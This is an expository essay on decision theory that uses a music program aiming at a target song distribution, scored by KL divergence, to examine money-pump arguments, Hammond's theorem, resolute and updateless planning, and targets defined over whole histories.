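Ex ante, the program should play a new song with probability 0.8 after tails. The overall probability of a new song is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the target. But once tails has come up, a program that rescores its options compares only the remaining mixture with the target, and so wants a new song with probability 0.4. The higher figure was there to make up for the familiar songs on heads, and heads can no longer happen. If the program follows its new preference, the overall probability of a new song is 0.2, and the ex ante divergence is:

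0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915

How much an exploiter can take depends on how the agent plans. A naive agent chooses the best plan at the start without asking whether it will carry it out. If it has entered 0.8 as its setting for tails and tails comes up, it finds that this setting is 0.335 nats from the target. It will then pay up to that amount to change the setting to 0.4, which it could have entered at the start.

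The exploiter can also charge a naive agent twice. Suppose the setting starts at 0.4. Before the toss, the program pays 0.05 nats to raise it to 0.8, because that removes a divergence of 0.0915. If the coin lands on tails, the program pays another 0.3 to lower the setting back to 0.4, so it has spent 0.35 nats and has its original setting again. If the coin lands on heads, it has spent 0.05 on a setting that it never uses. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post that argues for giving up the axiom, describes a pump of this form.

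A sophisticated agent foresees that it will want 0.4 after tails, so it cannot simply decide on 0.8. It will pay up to 0.0915 at the start for a device that binds it to 0.8. A resolute agent enters 0.8, keeps to it after tails, and pays nothing.

The table gives the expected loss (divergence plus payments) under two arrangements. In the first, changing the setting after tails costs 0.3. In the second, changing it is free, but the program can buy a binding device for 0.05 before the toss.

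| Way of planning | Change costs 0.3 | Change is free, binding costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.2415 | 0.0915 |
| Sophisticated | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Resolute | 0 | 0 |

The sophisticated agent does well under the first arrangement because the charge for changing its mind acts as a binding device. It enters a setting just under 0.78, where it could gain slightly less than 0.3 by changing after tails, so changing is never worth the charge. The naive agent declines the binding device offered under the second arrangement because it expects to keep to its plan anyway.

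These sums shrink as the target becomes more peaked. With a target of (0.99, 0.01) and the same coin, the agent initially wants a new song after tails with probability 0.02, but once it rescores, it wants one with probability 0.01. The difference is worth only 0.0015 nats at the start, so a sophisticated agent would pay at most that much to bind itself. An exploiter therefore has little to gain from an agent with a hard goal, unless a nat is worth a lot of money.

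### Gustafsson's money pump for independence

Gustafsson turns this kind of situation into a general argument for independence. The argument applies to any agent whose preference between two lotteries reverses when both are mixed with the same third lottery. The music program with the target (0.7, 0.3) is such an agent, since it prefers A to B but prefers a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of B to getting A for certain.

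The program starts with a free ticket for that mixture. A biased coin will play a new song on heads, with probability 0.3, and a familiar one on tails. The program knows what will happen next:

1. Before the toss, someone offers to leave the program alone for a fee of 0.1. If it pays, it keeps the ticket and receives no more offers.
2. If it declines and the coin lands on tails, the familiar song plays.
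3. If it declines and the coin lands on heads, it may swap the new song for a familiar one at no charge.

The program reasons backwards. If the coin landed heads, it would swap, because it prefers A to B, so a familiar song would play however the coin landed. Declining the first offer therefore leads to a loss of 0.357, while accepting it leads to a loss of 0.1, so the program pays. It could have had the same ticket for free by declining both offers. Because it pays before the toss, it is worse off by 0.1 whichever way the coin lands.

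Any fee below 0.357 would work, which is also the most the program would pay to keep the result of the toss hidden.

The argument has six premises:

- Backward induction: a rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- Unexploitability: a rational agent that knows the decision problem doesn't pay for what it could have kept for free.
- A form of continuity: an agent that prefers one lottery to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
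- Decision-tree separability: a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach.
- Possibility: an agent could face this decision problem.
- Preferential invulnerability: preferences that would lead to exploitation in a possible situation are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

Philosophers often object to backward induction because it assumes that an agent will go on choosing rationally, and trusting itself to do so, after it has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson designed the pump to avoid this assumption. The offers end once the program pays, so the argument needs no claim about what would follow an irrational choice. If declining the fee were rational, the program would still be rational after declining, so it would swap if the coin landed on heads. Declining would then lead to a worse result than paying, so declining is not rational.

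A KL agent has the small margin that the continuity premise requires, since the difference in scores gives its exact size. The KL formula doesn't determine whether the agent satisfies separability, because the agent could apply it once to the entire problem or again at every step to whatever remains. A program that computes its policy before the run and follows it will keep the new song after heads and has no reason to pay the fee, but one that replans with the same target after every event will make the swap.

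### A pump for a program that already has its coin toss

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses another pump against the Allais preferences. It applies to agents whose preference between two lotteries depends on what else is in the mixture. Such an agent might prefer M to N when each has a 50% chance of being replaced by one lottery, but N to M when the replacement is a different lottery. These preferences violate a condition Gustafsson calls "independence for constant outcomes".

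A KL agent doesn't show the Allais pattern, but it violates this condition too. If its target is an even split between A and B, it prefers A to B when the other half of the mixture is B, and B to A when the other half is A. Gustafsson's pump, applied to this agent, is a version of the repeated coin toss in which the agent looks ahead.

The program starts with a free coin toss between a familiar and a new song, which already matches its target. It knows that after the coin lands it will be able to buy a second toss for 0.2, and that it would do so, because the song would then be settled and a fresh toss would seem worth 0.693. Before the free toss, someone offers to cancel that later opportunity for 0.1. The program accepts, because it prefers paying 0.1 for even odds to paying 0.2 for them. It could have had even odds for free by letting the first toss stand.

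The cancellation fee is needed because without it the program would not always end up with the same song and less money. It would still waste 0.2 nats, but the second toss might bring a different song from the first. Gustafsson reserves the term "money pump" for cases in which the agent ends up with the same thing at a loss, however the chance events turn out. An earlier case of his, from *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, does not meet that standard.

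This argument adds only one premise, a weak dominance principle. If two gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but one costs more in every outcome, the agent must prefer the cheaper one. A KL agent satisfies this principle because the gambles have equal divergences and differ only in cost. Gustafsson considers the principle acceptable even to people who dislike risk.

### Which version of independence?

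The ticket pump supports only a weak version of independence, which forbids an agent that prefers M to N from preferring the mixture with N to the mixture with M. Expected utility theory needs a stronger version, which requires the agent to strictly prefer the mixture with M and so rules out indifference.

Gustafsson extends the argument to ties by adding a small fee. With the target (0.7, 0.3), the program prefers A to B but is indifferent between A for certain and a mixture of about 0.29 A and 0.71 B. Suppose one version of A carries a fee of 0.1. The program still prefers this version to B, with a loss of 0.457 against 1.204. But when each is given a 0.71 chance, with a 0.29 chance of A without the fee, the program prefers the mixture containing B, with a loss of 0.357 against 0.428. The fee has turned the tie into a preference reversal, so the ticket pump applies again.

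The strongest version of the independence axiom requires an agent to rank two lotteries exactly as it ranks their mixtures with any third, ties included. A program with an even target violates it because A and B are equally good, but a fair coin toss between them is better than A. Adding a fee of 0.1 to B produces another reversal, because B is now worse than A, but an even mixture of the two has a loss of only 0.05, against 0.693 for A alone.

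| Version of independence | Premises beyond the six | How a KL agent violates it |
|---|---|---|
| No reversals | None | Target (0.7, 0.3): prefers A to B, but prefers 0.7 A and 0.3 B to A |
| Constant outcomes | A higher charge on every outcome makes a gamble worse | Target (0.5, 0.5): prefers A when the other half is B, and B when it is A |
| Strict preference carries over to mixtures | Completeness, transitivity, and a charge on part of a mixture makes it worse | Target (0.7, 0.3): prefers A to B, but finds 0.29 A and 0.71 B as good as A |
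| Mixtures always rank as their parts do | The same, and any charge makes a lottery worse | Target (0.5, 0.5): finds A and B equally good, but prefers a fair toss to A |

A KL agent satisfies all the added premises as long as its divergences are finite and money is a separate cost. But the extra arguments are hardly needed against it, because it violates even the weakest version of independence whenever its target gives two or more outcomes positive probability. If the target gives A and B equal probability, for example, the agent prefers a 0.1 chance of A and a 0.9 chance of B to B for certain. When each option is mixed half and half with A, the preference reverses, because the mixture of B and A matches the target exactly.

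### Targets that contain a zero

An agent whose target gives some outcome zero probability can be exploited in another way, even without a chance event between its choices. Suppose the target is (0.7, 0.3, 0), where C is again the song with offensive lyrics. The program will pay any finite sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of C, because that risk makes its divergence infinite.

Gustafsson's argument for continuity uses a pump of this type. An exploiter gives the agent a lottery with a minute chance of disaster and charges a fixed amount to take it away. The agent pays that amount however small the chance is. It gets a little safety for its money, so this isn't quite a money pump, and Gustafsson allows that the principle the agent violates may be less plausible than unexploitability. A designer who chose the zero deliberately might approve of the purchase, though probably not at every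 price.

The opposite case is worse for the designer. A program that can't avoid a small risk of C ranks all its options as equally bad, so it has no reason not to give away all its money.

### Does paying for a binding device count?

Whether foresight protects an agent that violates independence depends partly on what counts as a money pump. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune. They predict their own later choices, so they never adopt a plan they will later abandon, and nobody can charge them for switching back and forth.

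Elliott Thornley replied in a 2026 comment that this isn't so on the usual definition of a money pump, which Gustafsson uses. Sophisticated agents who violate independence sometimes settle for a plan that is worse ex ante than another available plan, and Thornley counts that as a money pump. The post's author agreed and added a note to the text. The revised position is that sophisticated choice prevents exploitation through a series of separately attractive trades but can still leave the agent with a dominated plan, while a resolute agent avoids both problems.

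The music program's losses fit this correction. With foresight, the program never pays once to raise a setting and again to lower it. But it does pay 0.05 for a device that holds it to a setting it could have entered and kept for free, and 0.1 to keep a ticket it already owned.

One could defend the program on the grounds that the free plan isn't really open to it when it makes these payments. It can enter 0.8, but it can't stop itself from changing that setting after tails. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of agents with cyclic preferences and agrees that the payment is sensible, given what the agent would do later. He criticises the preferences instead, because they are why the agent can't rely on itself. This criticism applies to a KL agent only if rescoring is part of its preferences. A designer who had specified only a target and a formula could reply that the fault lies in the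 replanning.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that doing badly in sequential choices doesn't establish that an agent's preferences are irrational if the agent values lotteries in their own right, rather than only for the outcomes they might bring. An agent whose goal is the distribution itself values lotteries in this way, but it still loses the 0.1 nats even if its preferences are rational.

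## Is keeping to a plan a sound defence?

A KL agent can keep to its plan without acting against its preferences if its goal concerns the whole distribution of outcomes as seen from a fixed starting point. This answers the main philosophical objection to the defence. But the agent then has to keep track of things that didn't happen, and its choices depend on where the starting point is.

### Hammond's theorem

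The debate about plans centres on a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), he proved in effect that an agent must satisfy independence if, in every possible finite decision tree, it keeps to the plan it judged best at the outset (dynamic consistency) and ignores parts of the tree it can no longer reach (decision-tree separability).

Suppose an agent prefers lottery M to lottery N, and let K be any third lottery. The agent faces a decision tree that starts with a coin toss, where heads has probability w. On tails the agent gets K, and on heads it chooses between M and N.

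1. By separability, K cannot affect the choice after heads, because the agent can no longer get K. It therefore chooses as it would if M and N had been the only options from the start, and takes M.
2. Seen from before the toss, the plan to take M is a lottery with a chance w of M and 1 − w of K. The plan to take N is the same lottery with N in place of M.
3. By dynamic consistency, the agent's choice after heads is part of the plan it judged best. Since it takes M and not N, it must have ranked the mixture with M above the mixture with N.

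The argument works for any M, N, K and w, so it implies the independence axiom. It also covers ties. If M and N are equally good, both are acceptable after heads, so both plans must be acceptable at the start.

The music program with target (0.7, 0.3) can't satisfy both separability and dynamic consistency in its biased-coin problem. If the coin lands tails, a familiar song (A) plays. If it lands heads, which has probability 0.3, the program chooses between A and a new song (B). Separability then requires it to choose A, but dynamic consistency requires B.

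Hammond's own premises differ slightly from these. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) published a plain-language summary of them that an AI model wrote and Hammond praised. One premise, which Hammond calls "consequentialism", is that two trees with the same achievable consequences must lead the agent to the same consequences, whatever their shapes. This premise takes the place of dynamic consistency in the third step above. Another premise, which is close to separability, is that the agent treats the part of a tree still ahead of it as it would if that part were the whole tree. Many later writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability.

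A resolute KL agent satisfies the premise about shape. It gets the 0.7 and 0.3 mixture whether it chooses the mixture directly or reaches it through the coin toss. A sophisticated agent gets the mixture if it can choose it directly, but in the tree it ends up with A for certain, because it foresees that it would play A on heads. It keeps separability but violates the premise about shape.

Hammond later derived independence again from a condition on planning called "prerationality", which concerns avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. An agent that violates independence therefore has to reject a premise rather than look for a gap in the 1988 proof. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends rejecting separability, on the grounds that the theorem makes independence sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. An exploiter can't profit from a change of mind if the agent always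 follows through on its plans.

### Reasons for giving up separability

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended keeping to a plan. He argued that a risk a person has already borne can still matter after it has passed, much as what someone ate for lunch can affect what they want for dinner. Someone who ranks whole lotteries non-linearly already denies that the branches of a lottery have separate values, so requiring them to ignore past branches in a decision tree assumes the point in dispute.

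Machina's agent therefore evaluates its remaining options together with the risks it has borne. For a KL agent, this means choosing the lottery r for the present branch that minimises:

KL( w r + (1 − w) k ‖ p )

Here w is the probability that the present branch had at the start, k is the distribution of outcomes over all the other branches, and p is the target. The agent would match its target exactly with:

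r = ( p − (1 − w) k ) / w

If some component of this r is negative, the other branches already produce too much of that outcome, and the agent can only get as close to its target as possible. In the example above, w is 0.3 and k gives A for certain. The formula gives B a probability of (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, so the program plays a new song after heads, as it planned.

The philosopher Edward McClennen called this way of choosing "resolute choice" and defended it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* explains that he found two hidden premises in arguments that violating an axiom leads to exploitation. One is separability. The other is plan reduction, the premise that an agent should value a plan as it values the lottery the plan produces. A KL agent that scores its overall distribution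 accepts plan reduction, so it needs to reject only separability.

McClennen's argument is partly practical. A resolute agent does better than a sophisticated one, by a standard both accepted before the coin landed, because it needs no binding device.

Garrabrant reaches a similar position from the study of "updateless" agents, which choose a policy for all possible observations at once and don't revise their goals after observing something. In a 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he argues that every argument for utility functions he knows of assumes that an agent, after making an observation, stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. He thinks an agent that is stable under reflection wouldn't do that.

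Alice and Bob, the married couple from his example about fairness, illustrate the idea. Bob's job offer in California doesn't come, which leaves them with Atlanta, their agreed fallback. Someone then offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. They refuse because Bob had an 80% chance of getting what he most wanted, and they still count that chance in his favour.

Garrabrant then considers a case with no prior plan. Suppose the couple had expected to move to California and never discussed the alternative, and then the job disappears overnight. They can still ask what they would have decided if they had considered this possibility in advance, and go to Atlanta. An updateless agent goes further than a resolute agent in McClennen's sense, because it keeps to plans it would have made as well as plans it has made.

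This defence suits a KL agent better than it suits most agents, because of the form of its objective. For an expected-utility maximiser, the value of a plan is w times the expected utility of the present branch plus 1 − w times that of the others. The second part is constant once the coin has landed, so the agent can drop it without changing any choice. The divergence doesn't split this way when the same outcomes can occur on different branches. For example, whether a new song on heads brings the distribution closer to the target depends on how many new songs there are on tails.

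### Gustafsson's objections

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends separability by asking what being resolute would involve. Gustafsson finds six proposals in the literature and rejects all of them.

| Approach | What happens once the agent has adopted a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers to deviate | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
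| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan | If it needs new preferences to be safe, the old ones were irrational |
| Constraint | It can no longer deviate | Making a plan doesn't take away the ability to break it |
| Second-order | It has a higher-level preference for being steadfast | Such a preference belongs among its overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision gives no reason to care about the plan now |
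| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This is no help when the agent does prefer to deviate |

Defenders of the counter-preferential approach point out that following the plan leaves the agent better off than it would have been without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent's alternative is to deviate from the plan, which it prefers, and it can no longer get the result of having had no plan.

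He also argues against revision and constraint that if an agent can change its preferences or bind itself at the start, the decision tree should include that as an extra option. Taking the option could also involve a loss. If the music program would lose 0.4 nats by binding itself, more than the 0.357 nats it would lose by playing familiar songs whatever happens, it will decline to bind itself and face its original problem again.

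In the 2026 debate on the independence axiom, Thornley condensed these objections into a dilemma. A resolute agent may be acting against its preferences at the moment of choice, which seems irrational. Otherwise, it has changed its preferences, and its success doesn't vindicate the ones it started with.

### A preference that never changes

The post's author replied to Thornley that, as a third possibility, an agent may have a preference about the whole course of events and keep it throughout. At every point it wants to do what the best overall plan prescribes, so it neither overrides a preference nor replaces one. It seems to do one or the other only to someone who assumes that its real preferences must concern what is still possible.

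The example in *On The Independence Axiom* is an agent from ergodicity economics, an approach in which a gambler maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This agent is a poor test of the reply. Several commenters doubted that it violates independence, since someone who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth often makes the same choices. Another commenter pointed out that expected-utility maximisers also stick to their plans. The post needed a case in which the agent follows its plan even though re-evaluating later would favour deviating.

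The music program provides one. After heads, it can score its two options in two ways.

| Choice after heads | Divergence of what can still happen | Divergence of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar song | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| New song | 1.204 | 0 |

After the toss, a program that scores only what can still happen prefers the familiar song and would have to override that preference to keep to its plan, so Thornley's dilemma applies to it in full. The dilemma doesn't apply to a program that scores the whole plan, because it still prefers the new song, as it did before the toss. The author's reply therefore works for a KL agent only if its objective was always the divergence of the whole plan. It doesn't help an agent that switched to that objective after someone pointed out that rescoring its options exposed it to exploitation.

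Gustafsson could still treat this program as a case of the fine-grained approach and ask why it should care, after the coin lands heads, about a plan it made earlier. But the program values a distribution, which its policy for heads helps determine, so it doesn't need to value the plan for its own sake. If its policy is to switch to a familiar song whenever the coin lands heads, a new song never had any chance of playing.

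The mother with one treat for two children is in the same position. If she would overrule the coin every time Abbie won, Abbie never had a chance, however fair the coin was. Letting the result stand is part of what makes the procedure fair. Bradley and Stefansson consider preferences for fairness as significant as aversion to risk, but note that philosophers have discussed them less often in this debate. Fairness is the better example for defenders of plans, because it gives a recognisable reason to care about a chance that didn't come up.

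*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post that rejects separability on updateless grounds, argues that Gustafsson's case against resoluteness presupposes separability. This is only partly fair. His objections to acting against one's preferences and to revising them don't depend on separability, but neither applies to an agent whose preferences favour the plan all along. His objection to the fine-grained approach does come close to presupposing separability, because he claims that the reasons for adopting a plan lose their relevance once the agent reaches the later choice. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what one may rationally prefer, not a purely formal requirement.

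So the disagreement is about which preferences are reasonable. One commenter in the 2026 debate argued that an agent without separability could satisfy its preferences better in its present circumstances. The program does give up 0.847 nats by the table's first column when it plays the new song after heads, but it would give up 0.357 nats by the second column if it played the familiar one. Each figure is a loss only for an agent that has the corresponding goal.

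Other arguments for independence don't depend on later choices. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses one that Benja Fallenstein made in 2012, about an imaginary genie that selects a complete plan on someone's behalf. It relies on the rule that if one possible result of an experiment would make an action look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, then the action should already look better. Preferences that violate independence can break this rule. The rule requires judging the action separately after each result, and a KL agent would reply that one shouldn't do that. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks that the shape of the whole distribution matters.

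Updatelessness itself doesn't favour a distributional goal either. As another commenter observed, an updateless agent can still obey independence by choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. Choosing a policy once and never reconsidering it protects an agent from being exploited for violating independence, but gives it no reason to do so.

### What the agent has to remember

A rescoring agent needs to know only its target and its present options. An agent that keeps to a plan also needs two quantities from Machina's formula: w, how probable its present branch was, and k, what would have happened on the others. It can store one number for each outcome, the total probability of reaching that outcome through the other branches, instead of the entire tree.

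Mistakes about these numbers substantially increase the divergence from the target. In the earlier fair-coin example with the target (0.6, 0.4), the program should play a new song with probability 0.8 after tails. If it has wrongly stored the probability of heads as 0.2, it calculates 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The overall probability of a new song is then 0.25, and the ex ante divergence is 0.050 nats, more than half of what it would be if the program forgot heads altogether.

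To keep to a plan, the program sometimes needs more than the odds. Suppose the target is even and a fair coin comes first, but now the program chooses the song on both branches. If it may not toss another coin, there are two best plans: a familiar song on heads and a new one on tails, or the reverse. Suppose it keeps no record of which plan it chose, works out the best plans again after the toss, and breaks ties in favour of the plan that now gives a familiar song. It will then play a familiar song on both branches, and the divergence will be 0.693 nats, even though on each branch it calculates that it is following a perfect plan. To avoid this, it has to remember which plan it adopted or use a tie-breaking rule that picks the same plan on both branches.

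The program is also vulnerable if it loses its record when it restarts and treats the current situation as the beginning. Anyone who can restart it after a chance event can then turn it into a rescoring agent, which is open to the same money pumps.

### Where the plan starts

An agent that keeps to a plan must also decide when the plan began. Most situations follow earlier chance events, and a KL agent's choice can depend on how many of those events it counts as part of the plan.

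Suppose the target is again (0.7, 0.3), and two fair coins determine whether the program gets a choice. If the first coin lands on heads, a familiar song plays. If it lands on tails, the program tosses the second coin, and a familiar song plays if that one lands on heads. If both land on tails, the program chooses and may play any mixture.

- Counted from before the first coin, the program's choice affects a quarter of the total probability. Even a new song for certain gives new songs only 0.25 overall, so that is the best it can do.
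- Counted from between the coins, the choice affects half the probability. The program matches its target by playing a new song with probability 0.6.
- Counted from after the second coin, the best probability is 0.3.

The table gives the divergence of each choice from each starting point.

| Chance of a new song after two tails | Counted from before the first coin | Counted from between the coins | Counted from after the second coin |
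|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 1.204 |
| 0.6 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.061 | 0 |

Each choice is best from one starting point and worse from the other two. The program, the target and the remaining options are the same throughout, and the KL formula gives no reason to prefer one column over the others.

An agent that plans from a very early starting point has little reason to randomise. If its present branch had only a small probability at the start, it can barely change the overall distribution, and its best choice is almost always the single outcome with the lowest ratio of k(x) to p(x). If the other branches give familiar and new songs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 1.14 and 0.67, so a program whose branch had a 1% chance plays a new song for certain. In effect it maximises expected utility on that branch, with ln(p(x)/k(x)) as the utility of outcome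 x, so someone who watched only that branch would see no sign of a target distribution.

Garrabrant's couple have the same difficulty. With the utilities used earlier and no coin tosses, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback when the chance of California is above 12.5%, and Boston when it is lower. Suppose the chance is 80% on Monday, bad news on Tuesday reduces it to 10%, and on Friday Bob learns that there will be no offer. They should move to Atlanta if they count from Monday, but to Boston if they count from Tuesday, when Boston scores 0.469 and Atlanta 0.461, so Alice and Bob benefit from different starting points.

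A rescoring program that could rewrite its own code before a coin toss would have a reason to become a plan-keeping program, because the change would improve its score at that moment. The new code would be written to serve that score, so it would count from the moment of rewriting. Two identical programs would therefore choose differently after two tails if one rewrote itself before the first toss and the other between the two tosses.

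The natural starting point is often the beginning of a task or session, because the distribution is supposed to hold over that period. For example, a target for the songs that new users hear first could start when a user signs up. The designer has to state the starting point as part of the goal, because otherwise "keep to the best plan" doesn't determine what the program should do.

The starting point matters only when the branches share outcomes. Suppose the target gives familiar songs 0.5, new songs 0.2 and jingles 0.3, and every branch that didn't happen would have played a jingle. If the program can now play only familiar and new songs, it should play them in a ratio of 5 to 2 wherever it starts counting, so the plan and the later choice agree. They would always agree if each outcome recorded the whole path that led to it, because no two branches could then share an outcome.

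## Does a target over whole histories remove the conflict?

A target over whole histories removes the conflict between an agent's plan and its later choices, as long as the target describes every chance event the agent will meet. A history is the ordered record of what happened, such as "the coin landed tails, then a familiar song played". But this changes the agent's goal, so the agent may miss the overall mix of songs the designer wanted.

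### The chain rule

Take a history with two stages, a coin result c and then a song x. The probability of a history is the probability of c times the probability of x given c, for both the achieved distribution q and the target p. The logarithm in the KL formula therefore splits in two:

ln( q(c,x) / p(c,x) ) = ln( q(c) / p(c) ) + ln( q(x|c) / p(x|c) )

Now average both sides over all histories, weighted by q. The first term on the right doesn't involve the song, so it averages to the divergence of the coin. For a given coin result, the second term averages to the divergence of the songs that follow that result. This gives the chain rule:

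KL of the history = KL( q(c)‖p(c) ) + Σ q(c) KL( q(x|c)‖p(x|c) )

*On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) states the same rule for continuous quantities and credits it to Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook.

Each coin result has its own term in the sum, and the agent's choice after tails affects only the tails term. The best plan therefore minimises each term separately. After tails, the agent conditions its target by dividing the target probability of each tails history by the total target probability of all tails histories. It then minimises the same term it minimised when it planned, so it has no reason to change its plan. This holds even if its options don't let it match the target exactly.

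Some measures of distance lack this property. Suppose the target gives tails a probability of 0.5 and a new song a probability of 0.4 after either result, but the coin lands tails 90% of the time. Before the flip, an agent that minimises the squared distance between the actual and target distributions plans to play a new song after tails with probability 0.444. Once the coin has landed tails and the agent has conditioned its target on that result, it prefers a probability of 0.4. An agent that minimises KL divergence chooses 0.4 both times.

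### The fair-coin tree again

In the earlier fair-coin problem, heads leads to a familiar song (A), and tails lets the program choose any mixture of A and a new song (B). The target covered only the songs, with probability 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Before the toss, the program's plan was to play B after tails with probability 0.8, but once tails came up, the probability that met the target was 0.4.

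Now suppose the target also covers the coin. It assigns heads and tails equal probability and gives songs A and B probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the coin shows, so "heads, then A" and "tails, then A" each have target probability 0.3, and the two histories with B each have 0.2. Heads always leads to A, so heads contributes half of ln(1/0.6), or 0.255 nats, whatever the program does. The table compares the two settings for tails.

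| Chance of B after tails | Songs overall (A, B) | Divergence from (0.6, 0.4), songs only | Divergence of the history, before the toss | Divergence after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.423 | 0.335 |

The program prefers 0.4 both before and after the toss, so nobody can charge it to raise the setting and then charge it again to lower it, and it doesn't need a binding device. After tails it does exactly what the rescoring program did. The exploitation stops because the program no longer prefers 0.8 at the start.

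The drawback is that songs overall come out at (0.8, 0.2). Applying the chain rule with the stages exchanged shows what the program gains. The history's divergence equals the divergence of the songs plus the average divergence of the coin given the song. This second part accounts for 0.164 of the 0.255 nats when the setting is 0.4, and for all 0.423 when it is 0.8. The target penalises any link between coin and song, and the link here is strong because a new song can play only after tails. A designer who cared only about songs would not mind that link.

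Such a designer could write a different history target, with A for certain after heads and (0.2, 0.8) after tails. The program can match this target exactly without ever changing its plan, and the overall distribution of songs is (0.6, 0.4). But the designer has to calculate the 0.8 from the coin's odds and what happens after heads, a calculation that a plan-keeping agent does for itself. If heads turned out to have probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, a program matching this target would play new songs 64% of the time.

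A history target can still make an agent compensate for events that happened. Suppose the program plays two songs, and the target gives AB and BA a probability of 0.45 each and AA and BB 0.05 each. After A has played, the conditioned target gives B a probability of 0.9. The program compensates for the familiar song it has played, but not for familiar songs that would have played if a coin had landed differently.

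The plan's starting point also stops mattering. In the earlier problem with two coins, suppose a program's target for songs is (0.7, 0.3) whatever the coins show. After two tails, it plays a new song with probability 0.3, wherever its plan began.

### Why Hammond's theorem still stands

Hammond proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it keeps to its plans and ignores what it can no longer reach. A KL agent with a history target does both, yet it violates independence. In the fair-coin example, it prefers "tails, then A" for certain (score −1.204) to "tails, then B" for certain (−1.609). Mixing each option half and half with "tails, then A" reverses this preference. The first option stays the same, but the second becomes an even mixture of the two histories, which scores −0.714.

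Hammond's proof needs a tree with a second chance event to turn this violation into inconsistent behaviour. One branch of that event would bring "tails, then A", and the other would offer a choice between "tails, then A" and "tails, then B". But if histories record every chance event, they record this one too, so the A on one branch is a different outcome from the A on the other. Because no outcome can appear on both branches, the tree the proof needs does not exist. A KL agent satisfies independence for mixtures whose branches share no outcomes, and these are the only mixtures that remain possible.

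The axiom does not involve time. Chew and Epstein (1989) point out that people often explain mixtures as two-stage lotteries, but that the time in these explanations is conceptual, not real. An agent with a history target can rank a mixture of two histories as a single distribution. But if someone tosses a coin to produce the mixture, the toss becomes part of each history.

A target over whole histories may remove the conflict, or it may only hide it in the description of outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss this issue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, using a case with three people. A decision-maker can give a good to the first person, or toss a coin between the other two, with a small loss to whoever wins. If outcomes record only who gets the good, honouring the coin toss violates separability, because after the toss it would be more efficient to give the good to the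 first person. If outcomes also record the chances each person had, honouring the toss satisfies separability, at least formally, though Bradley and Stefánsson allow that it may still violate the philosophical idea behind the condition. They also note that the one-stage version of the problem needs the same redescription, since otherwise a plan and the lottery it produces would no longer match.

The redescription is more convincing for some targets than for others. Gustafsson objected to fine-grained outcomes because a past decision gives no reason to care about a plan now. When the target for songs is the same after heads and tails, the program needs no such reason, because it can discard the result of the coin flip and still make the right choice. The target with (0.2, 0.8) after tails is harder to defend, because the program has to treat tails differently from heads, and the only explanation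 is what would have happened on heads.

The agent also still randomises. After tails, it strictly prefers a 40% chance of playing B to playing either song for certain. No expected-utility maximiser over histories would have this preference.

### Chance events the target leaves out

The conflict returns as soon as a chance event occurs that the target doesn't cover. Suppose the first coin has landed tails, and a second fair coin now decides whether A plays or the program gets to choose. If the target covers only the first coin, it is still (0.6, 0.4) at this point. The program then faces the original problem one step later, and the same money pumps work. An exploiter can create this situation by tossing their own coin.

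Adding the second coin to the target restores consistency but further reduces the share of new songs. If the target is (0.6, 0.4) whatever either coin shows, that share falls from 20% to 10%.

The program's own random draws can cause the same problem. If it draws a random number to choose the song and rescores its options before the song starts, it will pay for a fresh draw, just as the rescoring program paid for repeated coin tosses. The program avoids this if the draw and the song are a single event, with no chance to rescore in between. Alternatively, the target can include the draw and require the program to play the song the draw selected.

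The chain rule lets a designer specify a target over whole histories with one conditional distribution per step, instead of assigning a probability to each history. Twenty coin tosses, for example, have more than a million possible sequences but need only twenty steps. The target doesn't need the right probabilities for events outside the agent's control. If it assigns 50% to heads for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, every plan's divergence rises by the same 0.368 nats, so the ranking of plans stays the same. These probabilities cannot be zero, though, because the target would then define no conditional distribution for what follows if the event happens.

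### Recursive value equations

The chain rule also makes these problems easier to solve. Let V(h) be the lowest expected divergence that the agent can still achieve after history h. Then:

V(h) = min [ KL( q(·|h)‖p(·|h) ) + Σ q(x|h) V(h,x) ]

The minimum is over the distributions q(·|h) that the agent can produce for the next event x. The agent sets V to zero at the end and works backwards, using a recursion that control theorists call a Bellman equation. A target for songs alone has no Bellman equation in which the value depends only on the agent's situation and remaining options, because the best choice also depends on what would have happened in other branches.

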